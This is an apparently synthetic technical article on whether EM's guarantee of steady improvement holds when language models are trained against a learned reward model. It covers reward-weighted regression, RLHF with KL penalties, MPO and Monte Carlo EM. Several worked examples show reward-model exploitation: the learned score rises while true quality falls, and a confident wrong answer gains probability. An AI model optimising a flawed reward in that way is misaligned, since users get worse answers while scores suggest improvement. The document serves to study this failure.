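# Does the EM algorithm's guarantee of steady improvement hold when the objective is a learned reward model?

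## The EM guarantee and the reward model

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm is a standard method for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is missing. It works in repeated steps, none of which lowers the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Developers now use steps of the same form to train language models to score highly on a reward model, which is a second model fitted to human judgements about which answers are better. Does the guarantee of steady improvement hold when this learned score replaces the likelihood?

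The EM algorithm's guarantee of steady improvement holds for the learned value, the average score that the reward model gives to the language model's answers. It holds for the true value, the average actual quality of those answers, only under extra conditions.

### Two coins

Someone has two coins, A and B, of unknown bias. She picks one at random with equal probability, tosses it ten times, and records the results but not which coin she picked. She does this three times and gets 9, 6 and 2 heads. What is the bias of each coin?

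If she had recorded which coin she used in each round, she could estimate each coin's bias by dividing its heads by its tosses. If she knew the biases instead, she could work out which coin probably produced each round. She knows neither, so EM starts from a guess at the biases and alternates between the two calculations.

The initial guess is that A lands heads with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The round with nine heads then has probability 0.6⁹ × 0.4 ≈ 0.00403 if the coin was A, and 0.4⁹ × 0.6 ≈ 0.00016 if it was B. By Bayes' rule, the coin was A with probability 0.962. The same calculation gives 0.692 for the round with six heads and 0.081 for the round with two. Computing these probabilities is the E-step (for expectation). The M-step (for maximisation) re-estimates the biases as if each round belonged partly to A and partly to B in those proportions. Coin A receives 12.98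 heads in 17.35 tosses, so its new estimate is 0.748. Coin B receives the remaining 4.02 heads in 12.65 tosses, so its new estimate is 0.318.

A second iteration starts from these figures. The probabilities that the coin was A become 0.999, 0.760 and 0.002, and the estimates move to 0.770 and 0.278. The table gives the natural log of the likelihood for all thirty tosses and then for each round. Some sums differ in the last digit because of rounding.

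| | Start | After one iteration | After two iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for A | 0.600 | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Estimate for B | 0.400 | 0.318 | 0.278 |
| Log-likelihood, all rounds | −19.75 | −18.40 | −18.32 |
| Round with 9 heads | −6.17 | −4.69 | −4.52 |
| Round with 6 heads | −7.06 | −7.67 | −7.94 |
| Round with 2 heads | −6.53 | −6.05 | −5.86 |

The total rises at both iterations, but the round with six heads becomes less probable each time, because the estimates move towards the two extreme rounds and away from the middle one. This is consistent with EM's guarantee, which covers only the total, because the total is the objective. Other quantities can fall, even one as closely related as the probability of a single round.

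Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) named the algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, recognizing that statisticians had already invented the method many times for special cases. Their opening example, which has the same structure as the coins, sorts 197 animals into four genetic categories, the first of which combines two underlying types. Their estimate of the one unknown parameter started at 0.5, rose to 0.608 and then 0.624, and matched the exact answer to seven decimal places after eight steps. Each step reduced the error to about 13% of its previous value. They traced this ratio to the share of information lost by combining the two types, so EM converges faster when less information is missing.

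### Why the likelihood cannot fall

Write d for the observed data, z for the hidden part (here, which coin produced which round) and θ for the parameters. The objective is the log-likelihood, L(θ) = log p(d | θ). It is awkward to maximise directly, so at each step EM maximises a simpler function in its place, a surrogate g(θ). The surrogate has to be of a particular kind. A minoriser of L at the current point θ_old is a function g that meets two conditions:

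- the bound: g(θ) ≤ L(θ) for every θ;
- contact: g(θ_old) = L(θ_old).

So the graph of g lies nowhere above the graph of L, and the two meet at the point where the algorithm currently stands. Let θ_new be the point that maximises g. Then

L(θ_new) ≥ g(θ_new) ≥ g(θ_old) = L(θ_old).

The proof that L(θ_new) ≥ L(θ_old) has three steps. First, L(θ_new) ≥ g(θ_new) because g is a lower bound on L. Second, g(θ_new) ≥ g(θ_old) because the M-step chose θ_new to increase g. This step relies on neither the bound nor the contact condition. Third, g(θ_old) = L(θ_old) by the contact condition.

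The argument fails if either the bound or contact is missing. Suppose the bound holds but contact does not, with L(θ_old) = 10 and g(θ_old) = 6. Raising the surrogate g from 6 to 7 guarantees only that L is now at least 7, so L may have dropped from 10 to 8. Now suppose contact holds but the bound does not. Then g can rise from 10 to 12 at a point where L is only 5, and the algorithm will move there because g is higher.

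A minoriser is only useful if someone can construct one, and for missing-data problems Jensen's inequality does the job. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. (For the numbers 1 and 4, the logarithm of the average is 0.92 and the average of the logarithms is 0.69.) Let q(z) be any probability distribution over the hidden part that covers all its possible values. Then

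L(θ) = log Σ_z p(d, z | θ) = log Σ_z q(z) · [p(d, z | θ) / q(z)] ≥ Σ_z q(z) · log [p(d, z | θ) / q(z)].

Take the right-hand side as g(θ). The bound now holds whatever q is. For contact, split p(d, z | θ) into p(z | d, θ) · p(d | θ), and g becomes

g(θ) = L(θ) − KL( q ‖ p(z | d, θ) ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q / p), measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The gap between surrogate and objective is exactly a KL divergence, so setting q(z) = p(z | d, θ_old) closes it at θ_old. The E-step computes this q. In the coin example, q is the set of probabilities 0.962, 0.692 and 0.081.

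For the first iteration with the coins, the chain is −18.40 ≥ −18.73 ≥ −19.75 = −19.75. The M-step raised the surrogate by 1.02, while the log-likelihood rose by 1.35. The other 0.33 is the KL gap that opened between the two functions when the estimates moved. Dempster and colleagues proved the theorem in this form. They wrote the gain in log-likelihood as the gain in a function Q (g without a term that does not depend on θ) plus a remainder that is nonnegative by Jensen's inequality.

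Their theorem also holds when the M-step improves the surrogate without fully maximising it, because the middle inequality requires only g(θ_new) ≥ g(θ_old). Any strict improvement in the surrogate also strictly improves the likelihood. They called this generalised EM, and it is the version that matters for large models, because exact maximisation over billions of parameters is infeasible.

The guarantee depends more on a full E-step than on a full M-step. In *A View of the EM Algorithm*, Neal and Hinton (1998) treated the surrogate as a function of both q and θ, which the E-step maximises over q and the M-step over θ. This led them to a variant in which each E-step recalculates the distribution of only one hidden variable. It converged faster than ordinary EM on a mixture problem. But a partly outdated q leaves a gap between the surrogate and the likelihood at the current θ, so the likelihood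 can fall on some steps even though the surrogate rises at every step.

None of the three links in the chain depends on missing data. In *The MM Alternative to EM*, Wu and Lange (2010) present EM as a special case of a wider family, MM, which stands for minorise-maximise in maximisation problems. The user of an MM algorithm finds a minoriser by manipulating inequalities, often without any hidden variable, and the same ascent proof applies. Hunter and Lange had already argued that the approach should be part of every statistician's standard toolkit in *A Tutorial on MM Algorithms* (2004), which extends it to constrained problems. The guarantee can carry over to rewards only because the objective can be any function for which a minoriser exists.

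### What the guarantee leaves open

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop well below the maximum. If the coin example starts with 0.5 for both coins, EM splits every round evenly between A and B. Both estimates become 17/30 ≈ 0.567 after the first iteration and don't change again. The log-likelihood rises from −20.79 to −20.53 and stays there, although two iterations from a better start reached −18.32. This point is a saddle, because moving both estimates up or down together lowers the likelihood, while moving them apart raises it. A small random change to the estimates is enough to move EM away from a saddle point, as Dempster and colleagues noted, but it doesn't help at a local maximum. *Theory and Use of the EM Algorithm* (Gupta and Chen, 2010) describes the usual practice for that case, which is to run EM from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest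 likelihood.

The ascent theorem does not establish that the estimates converge. The 1977 paper argued separately for convergence, and that argument contained a mistake, which does not affect the ascent theorem. Wu (1983) gave a sound treatment in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*. For curved exponential families with a compact parameter space, a broad class of models, he showed that every limit point of an EM sequence is a stationary point, where the likelihood has zero slope. To prove convergence to the unique maximum-likelihood estimate, he needed a likelihood with a single peak and a condition on derivatives. More recently, *Convergence of the EM algorithm via proximal techniques* (2026) identifies cases in which the whole sequence of estimates converges, using the KL gap as a regulariser, a term that discourages large moves. In the formula for g above, this term is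 subtracted from L as a penalty for changing the inferred distribution of the hidden data.

The likelihood can also go up while the fit becomes worthless, even when every step satisfies the theorem. Gupta and Chen give the example of a mixture of ten bell curves, where EM may assign a single data point to one of the curves and shrink that curve's spread to zero. The density at that point then grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. They address this by adding a prior, which marks some parameter values as implausible from the outset, and maximising the surrogate plus the logarithm of the prior. The ascent proof still holds, but it now guarantees that log-likelihood plus log-prior never falls, and the likelihood alone may decrease.

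A rising likelihood also doesn't show that the model is right. If the woman with the coins sometimes used a third one, EM would still return two biases and the log-likelihood would go up at every step.

Gupta and Chen's statement of the theorem requires that the set of possible complete data not depend on θ, a condition that has a parallel in the reward case. In their counterexample, a quantity is uniformly distributed between 0 and θ, so changing θ makes some values possible or impossible, and monotonicity may fail.

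### Policies, preferences and reward models

A language model takes a prompt x, such as a question, and draws a response y from a probability distribution that depends on x. This distribution is called the policy, π(y | x). Training changes the policy to make good responses more probable.

Let r(x, y) be the true reward, meaning how good response y to prompt x is by the designers' standard. Developers can't observe r during training, so they ask people to compare responses. Comparing is easier than writing, since most people can tell which of two answers is more polite even if they couldn't write the ideal polite answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a model on answers written by people, then collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a reward model to those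 comparisons, and finally optimise the policy against that reward model. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, the fixed earlier policy from which training starts.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL replies "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. The data include only that preference, which has several possible explanations. The preferred answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, so a reward model that had learned to score length would fit this pair as well as one that had learned to score accuracy. Only other pairs, where the shorter answer is correct, can distinguish the two.

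The step from comparisons to scores goes through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a latent score and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The learned reward r̂ is the function that makes the recorded preferences most probable under this formula. In practice, developers build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. If they train only that layer, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the model's internal features for the two responses.

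Comparisons can never reveal where zero lies on the scale. Add five points to every response to a given prompt and all the differences stay as they were, so the fit to the data is exactly as good. For the question at hand this does less damage than one might fear. Define the true value and the learned value of a policy as averages over prompts and over the policy's own responses:

J(π) = average of r(x, y), and Ĵ(π) = average of r̂(x, y), with y drawn from π(· | x).

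Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes the value of every policy by the same amount. The constant therefore affects the level of J but not whether J rises or falls from one policy to another. It does affect the reward-weighted update, the EM step for rewards, because that step multiplies each response's probability by its reward and so depends on the rewards themselves as well as their differences.

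The learned reward r̂ differs from the true reward r for two reasons. The first is estimation error. The comparisons are finite and noisy, and some kinds of response hardly appear in them, so the scores for those responses are close to guesswork. More data would help. The second is the assumption that the Bradley-Terry model's latent score is the true reward. If annotators reliably favour confident answers over correct ones, the score that best fits their choices measures confidence, and more comparisons of the same kind only help estimate that score more precisely. Liu and colleagues also stress that annotators differ among themselves, in which case a single latent score is already a compromise between several.

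Although r is missing and EM is a method for missing data, standard training against a reward model does not treat r as EM treats a hidden variable. In the coin example, the hidden variable is part of the model of the observed tosses. The E-step weights all its possible values by their probability, and the objective is still the likelihood of the observed tosses. In reward-model training, developers instead estimate r̂ once, freeze it, and then use it as the objective. No later step assigns probabilities to the other reward functions that would have explained the comparisons almost as well.

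When r̂ is frozen, Ĵ is a fixed function of the policy. If a surrogate is a lower bound on Ĵ and equals it at π_old, the same chain of inequalities applies with Ĵ in place of L, and gives Ĵ(π_new) ≥ Ĵ(π_old). The proof assumes nothing about how the reward model was obtained or whether it is accurate.

The learned value Ĵ can rise while the true value J falls. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses: a correct one, a vague one, and one that is long, confident and wrong. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the wrong answer a 3. The old policy produces the three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so J = 1.4 and Ĵ = 1.7. A new policy produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which raises Ĵ to 2.3 but lowers J to 0.8.

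Liu and colleagues give this danger as a reason for the penalty that developers commonly subtract from the learned reward, a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. A policy that moves too far from where it started may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without its responses getting any better. The penalty discourages such moves, but an ascent proof then applies to Ĵ minus the penalty, and neither term contains the true reward r.

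## Running EM on a learned reward

Jensen's inequality gave a minoriser for the likelihood because the likelihood is a sum of probabilities over the possible values of the hidden part. The learned value Ĵ is an average of scores, so using the same construction requires a way to interpret a score as a probability.

### Reward as the probability of success

Suppose the reward model's scores all lie between 0 and some maximum, r_max. After the policy produces a response y, imagine a biased coin that lands on "success" with probability r̂(x, y) / r_max. A response with the maximum score always succeeds, and one with half the maximum succeeds half the time. For a single prompt, the overall probability of success is

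P(success) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r̂(x, y) / r_max = Ĵ(π) / r_max.

Raising the learned value is therefore the same as raising the probability of success, which is a likelihood. The only observation is that success occurred, and the hidden variable is the response that led to it.

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) used a mapping of this kind to explain the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule Hinton proposed in 1989. They showed that under certain conditions the rule is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even though it can change the parameters by a large amount in one step. Ordinary gradient ascent has no such guarantee for large steps, because the gradient describes the objective only near the current point.

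### The bound and the two steps

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Let q be any distribution over responses that covers every response with a positive probability and a positive score. Jensen's inequality gives

log Ĵ(θ) = log Σ_y q(y) · [π_θ(y) r̂(y) / q(y)] ≥ Σ_y q(y) · log [π_θ(y) r̂(y) / q(y)].

Call the right-hand side g(θ). (Dividing by r_max would only subtract the same constant from both sides, so it can go.) As with the likelihood, the gap is a KL divergence:

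g(θ) = log Ĵ(θ) − KL( q ‖ q*_θ ), where q*_θ(y) = π_θ(y) r̂(y) / Ĵ(θ).

The E-step closes the gap at the current policy by setting q(y) = π_old(y) r̂(y) / Ĵ(θ_old). It multiplies each response's probability by its score and rescales so the results sum to one. The M-step then raises Σ_y q(y) log π_θ(y), the only part of g that depends on θ. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own responses, with more weight on high-scoring responses. Together, the two steps make up the reward-weighted update.

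The earlier example had a correct response, a vague one and a confident wrong one, with learned scores of 2, 1 and 3 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Multiplying each score by its probability gives 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to the learned value, 1.7. Dividing each product by 1.7 gives 0.588, 0.235 and 0.176. If the policy can represent any distribution, the M-step makes these the new probabilities, so the correct response rises from 0.5 to 0.588 and the confident wrong one rises from 0.1 to 0.176. The learned value rises to 1.94, and in logarithms the ascent chain is 0.663 ≥ 0.602 ≥ 0.531 = 0.531.

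Xu (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, states the general theorem for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The hidden part is the whole trajectory, which consists of the prompt, the reasoning and the final response. If the reward is positive, the E-step computes the reward-weighted distribution exactly, and the M-step does not lower the surrogate, then the step does not lower the average reward. The proof is the chain of inequalities for log Ĵ, plus the fact that Ĵ rises whenever its logarithm does.

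Xu notes that the reward may come from a learned reward model. But the paper's experiments use mathematics benchmarks, where a program can check the answers, so they do not test the theorem on learned rewards.

There is a second way to derive the M-step, which avoids the logarithm of Ĵ and shows why the scores must not be negative. For any positive number t, t ≥ 1 + log t, with equality at t = 1. Put t = π_θ(y) / π_old(y), multiply both sides by π_old(y) r̂(y), and add up over responses:

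Ĵ(θ) ≥ Ĵ(θ_old) + Σ_y π_old(y) r̂(y) · log [π_θ(y) / π_old(y)].

The right-hand side equals Ĵ at θ_old and never exceeds Ĵ elsewhere, so it minorises the learned value itself. Maximising it over θ is the same weighted fine-tuning as before. If a response had a negative score, multiplying by that score would reverse the inequality for that response, and the sum would no longer be a lower bound.

So a valid minoriser of the learned value always exists, given non-negative scores. The full conditions for Ĵ not to fall are these:

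- The scores are non-negative, and the current policy gives some probability to a response that scores above zero.
- The reward model stays fixed during the step. Retraining it changes the objective, and a rise in the old learned value then implies nothing about the new one.
- The E-step uses the exact weights for the current policy, which a finite sample of responses only approximates.
- The M-step does not lower the surrogate. It need not maximise it, as in generalised EM.

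Gupta and Chen's condition that the set of possible complete data not depend on θ also applies here, where the complete data are the responses with both a positive probability and a positive score. A language model meets the condition in principle, because its last operation, the softmax, turns any set of finite numbers into strictly positive probabilities. A policy stored as a plain table of probabilities doesn't meet it, because a single score of exactly zero sets a response's probability to zero, and no later reward-weighted update can raise it again.

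None of these conditions involves the true reward.

### Reward-weighted regression

The method's usual name, reward-weighted regression, comes from robotics. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control*, generalised Dayan and Hinton's framework and reduced a class of robot control problems to regression weighted by reward. In each round, the robot acts with its current policy, and the algorithm fits a new policy to the recorded actions, giving more weight to actions that earned higher rewards.

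How far does this get if one keeps going? Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, answered the question for policies without function approximation. That means the policy has a separate, freely adjustable probability for every action in every situation, where a neural network would use one set of parameters for all situations. Their setting also covers tasks with many steps. There the weight on an action a in state s is Q(s, a), the expected total of future rewards, discounted for delay, after taking that action and then following the current policy. Writing V(s) for the average of Q over the policy's actions, the update is

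π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

Their proof of improvement doesn't go through Jensen's inequality at all. For a single response to a single prompt it takes one line. The new learned value is the old average of r̂² divided by the old average of r̂, so

Ĵ_new − Ĵ_old = (variance of r̂ under the old policy) / Ĵ_old.

A variance is never negative. In the three-response example it is 0.41, and 0.41 / 1.7 = 0.24, which is the rise from 1.70 to 1.94. The formula also shows that the policy improves quickly when its responses differ a lot in score and not at all when they all score the same. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a related identity for success-or-failure rewards, where the exact update cannot lower the success rate. In tasks with many steps, Štrupl and colleagues show that V(s) does not fall in any state, and rises in every state where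 Q varies across the actions the policy takes.

They then prove that repeating the update leads to the best possible policy if the starting policy gives every action a positive probability (and, for continuous actions, varies smoothly enough). Unlike EM in general, the update can't get stuck at a saddle point or local maximum. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error shrinks at least geometrically, at a rate that depends on how close the second-best action comes to the best. With continuous actions, convergence can be slower. They also ran the update from 100 random starting policies on a small grid of four connected rooms, and it converged smoothly.

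Only part of this applies to language models. The guarantee of monotonic improvement still holds, since Xu's theorem allows any family of policies. But language models share parameters across prompts, and under function approximation Štrupl and colleagues expect convergence to a local optimum at best. When the reward is learned, the global optimum is the policy that always gives the response with the highest learned score, which in the running example is the confident wrong answer.

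An early application of EM to large language models used an automatic correctness check instead of a learned reward. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, ReST-EM, and tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled many solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems, kept the ones that passed the check, fine-tuned the original model on those, and repeated. With rewards of 0 and 1, the reward-weighted distribution is the model's own distribution restricted to correct solutions, so the E-step consists of discarding the incorrect samples.

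The method did clearly better than fine-tuning on solutions written by people. But the improvement diminished after a couple of rounds, which Singh and colleagues thought might be due to overfitting on a small set of problems. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the average reward on the training prompts, not the score on new ones. The automatic check was also an imperfect measure of good reasoning. In preliminary experiments, when they gave the model the correct answer as a hint on difficult problems, it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

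### The missing zero

Unlike a correctness check, a reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero, because the Bradley-Terry model determines its scores only up to a constant for each prompt. The scores can be negative, so someone has to choose a constant to add before they can serve as weights in the reward-weighted update.

Adding a constant to every score changes the size of the EM step. Suppose two responses are equally likely and have scores of 1 and 3. The update gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, which raises the expected learned reward from 2 to 2.5. If 10 is first added to both scores, the update instead gives probabilities of 11/24 ≈ 0.458 and 13/24 ≈ 0.542, and the expected reward on the original scale rises only from 2 to about 2.08.

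The guarantee holds in both cases, since adding a constant to the reward shifts the value of every policy equally. But the constant slows improvement, because the variance in the formula for the gain stays the same while the average in the denominator grows. Štrupl and colleagues describe this as a drawback of shifting rewards, and report that Dayan and Hinton had already observed the slowdown.

One remedy is to add just enough to every score to put the worst response slightly above zero, but this requires a lower bound on the scores, as Štrupl and colleagues point out. A typical reward model can output any real number, and nobody can check the score of every possible response, so a developer has to guess the bound. Guessing too high produces negative weights, and guessing too low makes the steps very small.

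### Exponentiating the scores

Another way to make scores positive is to replace r̂ with exp(r̂ / β), where β > 0 is often called the temperature. Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt then multiplies each of that prompt's weights by exp(c / β), which cancels when the E-step rescales them. At β = 1, scores of 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.119 and 0.881, whatever constant is added. Raising β to 10 makes the step smaller, giving probabilities of 0.450 and 0.550.

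The price is a different objective. Singh and colleagues write the probability of success as proportional to f(r), where f can be any non-decreasing function with non-negative values. EM then raises the average of f(r̂). If f is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, the quantity that cannot fall is the share of responses that score above the threshold. If f is the exponential, it is

log E[ exp(r̂ / β) ],

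where E denotes the average over the policy's responses. (Confusingly, people use the name reward-weighted regression for both the plain and the exponentiated version.)

This objective gives a lot of weight to rare, very high scores. For example, one policy might always score 5, while another scores 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.1. At β = 1, the exponential objective is 5 for the first policy and log(0.99 + 0.01 · e¹⁰) ≈ 5.40 for the second, so the second ranks higher despite its much lower average.

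For a single prompt, the average learned score cannot fall if the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately, because multiplying probabilities by any increasing function of the score moves probability towards higher-scoring responses. The average can fall when the policy can't adjust responses separately, which is the normal situation for a neural network.

Suppose training can change only how often the model answers in a plain style and how often in a flashy one. Plain answers always score 5. Flashy answers score 10 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. The model starts by using each style half the time. An exact EM step on the raw scores raises the use of the plain style to 98% and the learned value from 2.55 to 4.90. An exact step on the exponentiated scores at β = 1 instead raises the use of the flashy style to 60%. The exponential objective rises from 5.22 to 5.26,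 as the theorem guarantees, but the learned value drops from 2.55 to 2.07.

Štrupl and colleagues give a similar counterexample with random rewards. One action always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. Replacing each reward r with 3ʳ changes the averages to 3 and 11/3, so the worse action looks better. They use this example to refute Peters and Schaal's earlier claim that a class of increasing transformations would leave the optimal solution unchanged.

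A larger β reduces the distortion. Multiplying the objective by β allows comparison across temperatures and gives β log E[exp(r̂ / β)]. This quantity is never below Ĵ, and for large β it is close to Ĵ plus the variance of the scores divided by 2β. At β = 10, the gamble's value is 0.17, far below the certain option's value of 5. But a large β also makes the weights nearly equal, so each step is small.

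### Many prompts

Real training uses thousands of prompts. Let Ĵ(x) be the policy's average score on prompt x. One can average Ĵ(x) over prompts and then take the logarithm, or take the logarithm of Ĵ(x) for each prompt and then average. The first objective rises exactly when the overall learned value rises. The second gives much more weight to prompts on which the policy does badly.

Suppose a training step changes the success rates on two prompts from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.2. The average success rate falls from 0.50 to 0.45, but the average of the logarithms rises from −1.20 to −0.98, because doubling the low success rate outweighs the loss on the easy prompt. An EM guarantee that the average of the logarithms never falls would permit this step.

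The algorithms for the two objectives differ only in whether they divide the weight on each response by Ĵ(x). With the weight r̂(x, y), the M-step raises the overall average, as in Xu's theorem. Dividing by Ĵ(x) makes the weights for every prompt add up to the same total, and the M-step then raises the average of logarithms. Singh and colleagues derive their bound prompt by prompt, but their update formula omits the division, so it is the step for the overall average.

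Algorithms not presented as EM differ in the same way. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several popular methods for right-or-wrong rewards all raise the average of h(success rate) over prompts, but with different functions h. The simplest method has h(t) = t. Rejection sampling, which keeps only correct answers, corresponds to an h close to log t. For GRPO, a widely used method that compares several answers to the same prompt, h is close to arcsin √t, which is steep near both 0 and 1. With this h, the step in the example lowers the objective from 0.785 to 0.727.

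Combining the two choices gives four versions of the update. The table lists the quantity that an exact step cannot lower in each.

| Weight on a response | Weights rescaled over all prompts together | Weights rescaled within each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| r̂ | The learned value, Ĵ | Average over prompts of log Ĵ(x) |
| exp(r̂ / β) | Overall average of exp(r̂ / β) | Average over prompts of log E[exp(r̂ / β)] |

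The guarantee covers the learned value itself only in the top-left version, and only the bottom-right version is unaffected by the arbitrary constants in the scores. Exponentiating the scores does not remove these constants unless the weights are also rescaled within each prompt. If exponentiated weights are pooled over all prompts with β = 1, a prompt whose scores happen to be three points higher than another's gets e³ ≈ 20 times the weight, even though the offset has nothing to do with human preferences.

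### RLHF as an E-step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with the usual KL penalty also contains an exponential, though it isn't visible at first. Its objective is

Ĵ(π) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising this is a form of variational inference, the practice of approximating a complicated probability distribution by adjusting a simpler one. For one prompt, write both terms as a single average over π and collect everything inside one logarithm. The objective becomes

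β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* ), with π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes π* add up to one. Neither Z nor π* depends on the policy in training. Maximising the penalised objective is therefore the same as bringing π as close as possible to the fixed target π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result in this form for agents that take many actions, and calls π* a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, and the exponentiated reward is the evidence.

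In EM terms, log Z is the log-likelihood of success under the reference policy, and the penalised objective divided by β is a lower bound on it. Korbak and colleagues assume scores of at most zero so that exp(r̂) can be read as a probability. If the scores have a maximum, subtracting it meets this condition without changing π*. The policy being trained takes the role of q, the distribution over the hidden part. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore describes this kind of training as having only an E-step. Training only raises the lower bound towards the likelihood, which stays fixed because the reference policy that determines it never changes.

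In the three-response example, with the old policy as reference and β = 1, the target π* gives the correct, vague and wrong responses probabilities of 0.544, 0.160 and 0.296. The learned value rises from 1.70 to 2.14 and the penalty is 0.22, so the objective rises from 1.70 to 1.92, which is log Z, its maximum. The wrong answer has almost tripled in probability, but the policy still produces all three responses. Without the penalty, the best policy for Ĵ would give only the wrong one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would be a flaw even with a perfect reward, because a language model that can produce only one output has lost its variety.

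The penalised objective can rise at a given step without Ĵ rising, since moving the policy back towards the reference reduces the penalty. But the penalty is zero at the reference policy, where training starts, so any policy π with a higher penalised objective than the reference must also have a higher Ĵ, by at least β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways training can fail. The target may not reflect what people want, or the policy may not get close to the target. EM-style guarantees concern only the second. The target here depends on r̂, so an optimiser that reached π* exactly would reproduce any errors the reward model introduced.

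### A reference policy that moves

Some algorithms replace the reference policy with the latest policy after each round. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of these, MPO, for simulated robots. In the E-step, MPO reweights sampled actions by the exponential of their estimated future reward. In the M-step, it fits the policy network to the reweighted actions, with a limit on the KL divergence from the previous policy. The fitted network becomes the reference for the next round. Updating the reference restores the M-step that ordinary RLHF lacks, so the likelihood of success can rise from round to round.

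Abdolmaleki and colleagues prove that a version of the procedure never lowers its objective, provided the policy updates are small enough. That objective is the expected reward under a distribution q, minus β times the KL divergence between q and the policy π. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the average reward of π, the network that the developer will use. For a single response to a prompt, choosing the best q turns the objective into β log E[exp(r̂ / β)], with the average taken over π. This is the same exponential objective as before, which gives extra weight to rare high scores.

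Moving the reference also changes where training ends up. If every step is exact and the policy unrestricted, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r̂ / β) once more, and after n rounds

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( n · r̂(y) / β ).

This is the optimum of the ordinary RLHF objective with the original policy as reference and a penalty of β / n instead of β. Ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1. In the example, the confident wrong answer has a probability of 0.296 after the first round and more than 0.999 after the tenth. The KL penalty in each round limits how far the policy moves in that round, but not how far it moves from the original policy in total.

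## How practical training departs from the exact step

An exact EM step averages over every response the policy could give. Nobody can compute that average for a language model, so developers estimate it from a sample. They also tend to subtract a baseline from the scores, and many use a surrogate that doesn't come from Jensen's inequality. Any of these changes can make the learned objective fall, even when the reward model is frozen.

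### Finite samples

Ordinary EM runs into the same difficulty when the E-step involves an average with no closed form. Wei and Tanner proposed Monte Carlo EM for this case in 1990. It draws m values of the hidden part from their distribution under the current parameters, averages over them to estimate the surrogate, and maximises the estimate. But the estimated surrogate can rise while the exact one falls, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

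The correct, vague and confident wrong responses have learned scores of 2, 1 and 3 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If training samples four responses and draws the correct one twice and the vague one twice, a policy that fits the reward-weighted sample exactly gives the correct response a probability of 0.667, the vague one 0.333 and the confident wrong one zero. The learned value then drops from 1.70 to 1.67, whereas the exact step would have raised it to 1.94. The update lowers the learned value 39% of the time with samples of four, and less than 1% of the time with samples of 100.

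A sample that is large enough early on may be too small later, because the exact gain shrinks as the policy's responses get more similar scores, and sampling error can then exceed it. Neath (2012), in *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, notes that the estimates never converge if the sample size is fixed. The best result for that case is that, with large enough samples, the algorithm will very probably come close to the maximum at some point, but an analyst can't tell from the output when that happened.

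Caffo, Jank and Jones, in *Ascent-Based Monte Carlo EM* (2005), recover the ascent property with high probability by testing each step before accepting it. Let Δĝ be the estimated gain in the surrogate and SE the standard error of that estimate. The algorithm accepts the new parameters only if

Δĝ − z_α · SE > 0,

where z_α is a quantile of the normal distribution, 1.28 for one-sided confidence of 90%. If the lower limit is not positive, the algorithm enlarges the sample and tries again. For example, an estimated gain of 0.050 with a standard error of 0.040 has a lower limit of −0.001, so the step fails. Half as many draws again would cut the standard error to about 0.033, and the same estimated gain would then pass with a lower limit of 0.008. *Fast expectation-maximization algorithms for spatial generalized linear mixed models* (2019) uses this schedule, adding half the current sample after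 each failure. Its samples are typically small in the early iterations and grow as the estimates approach the optimum.

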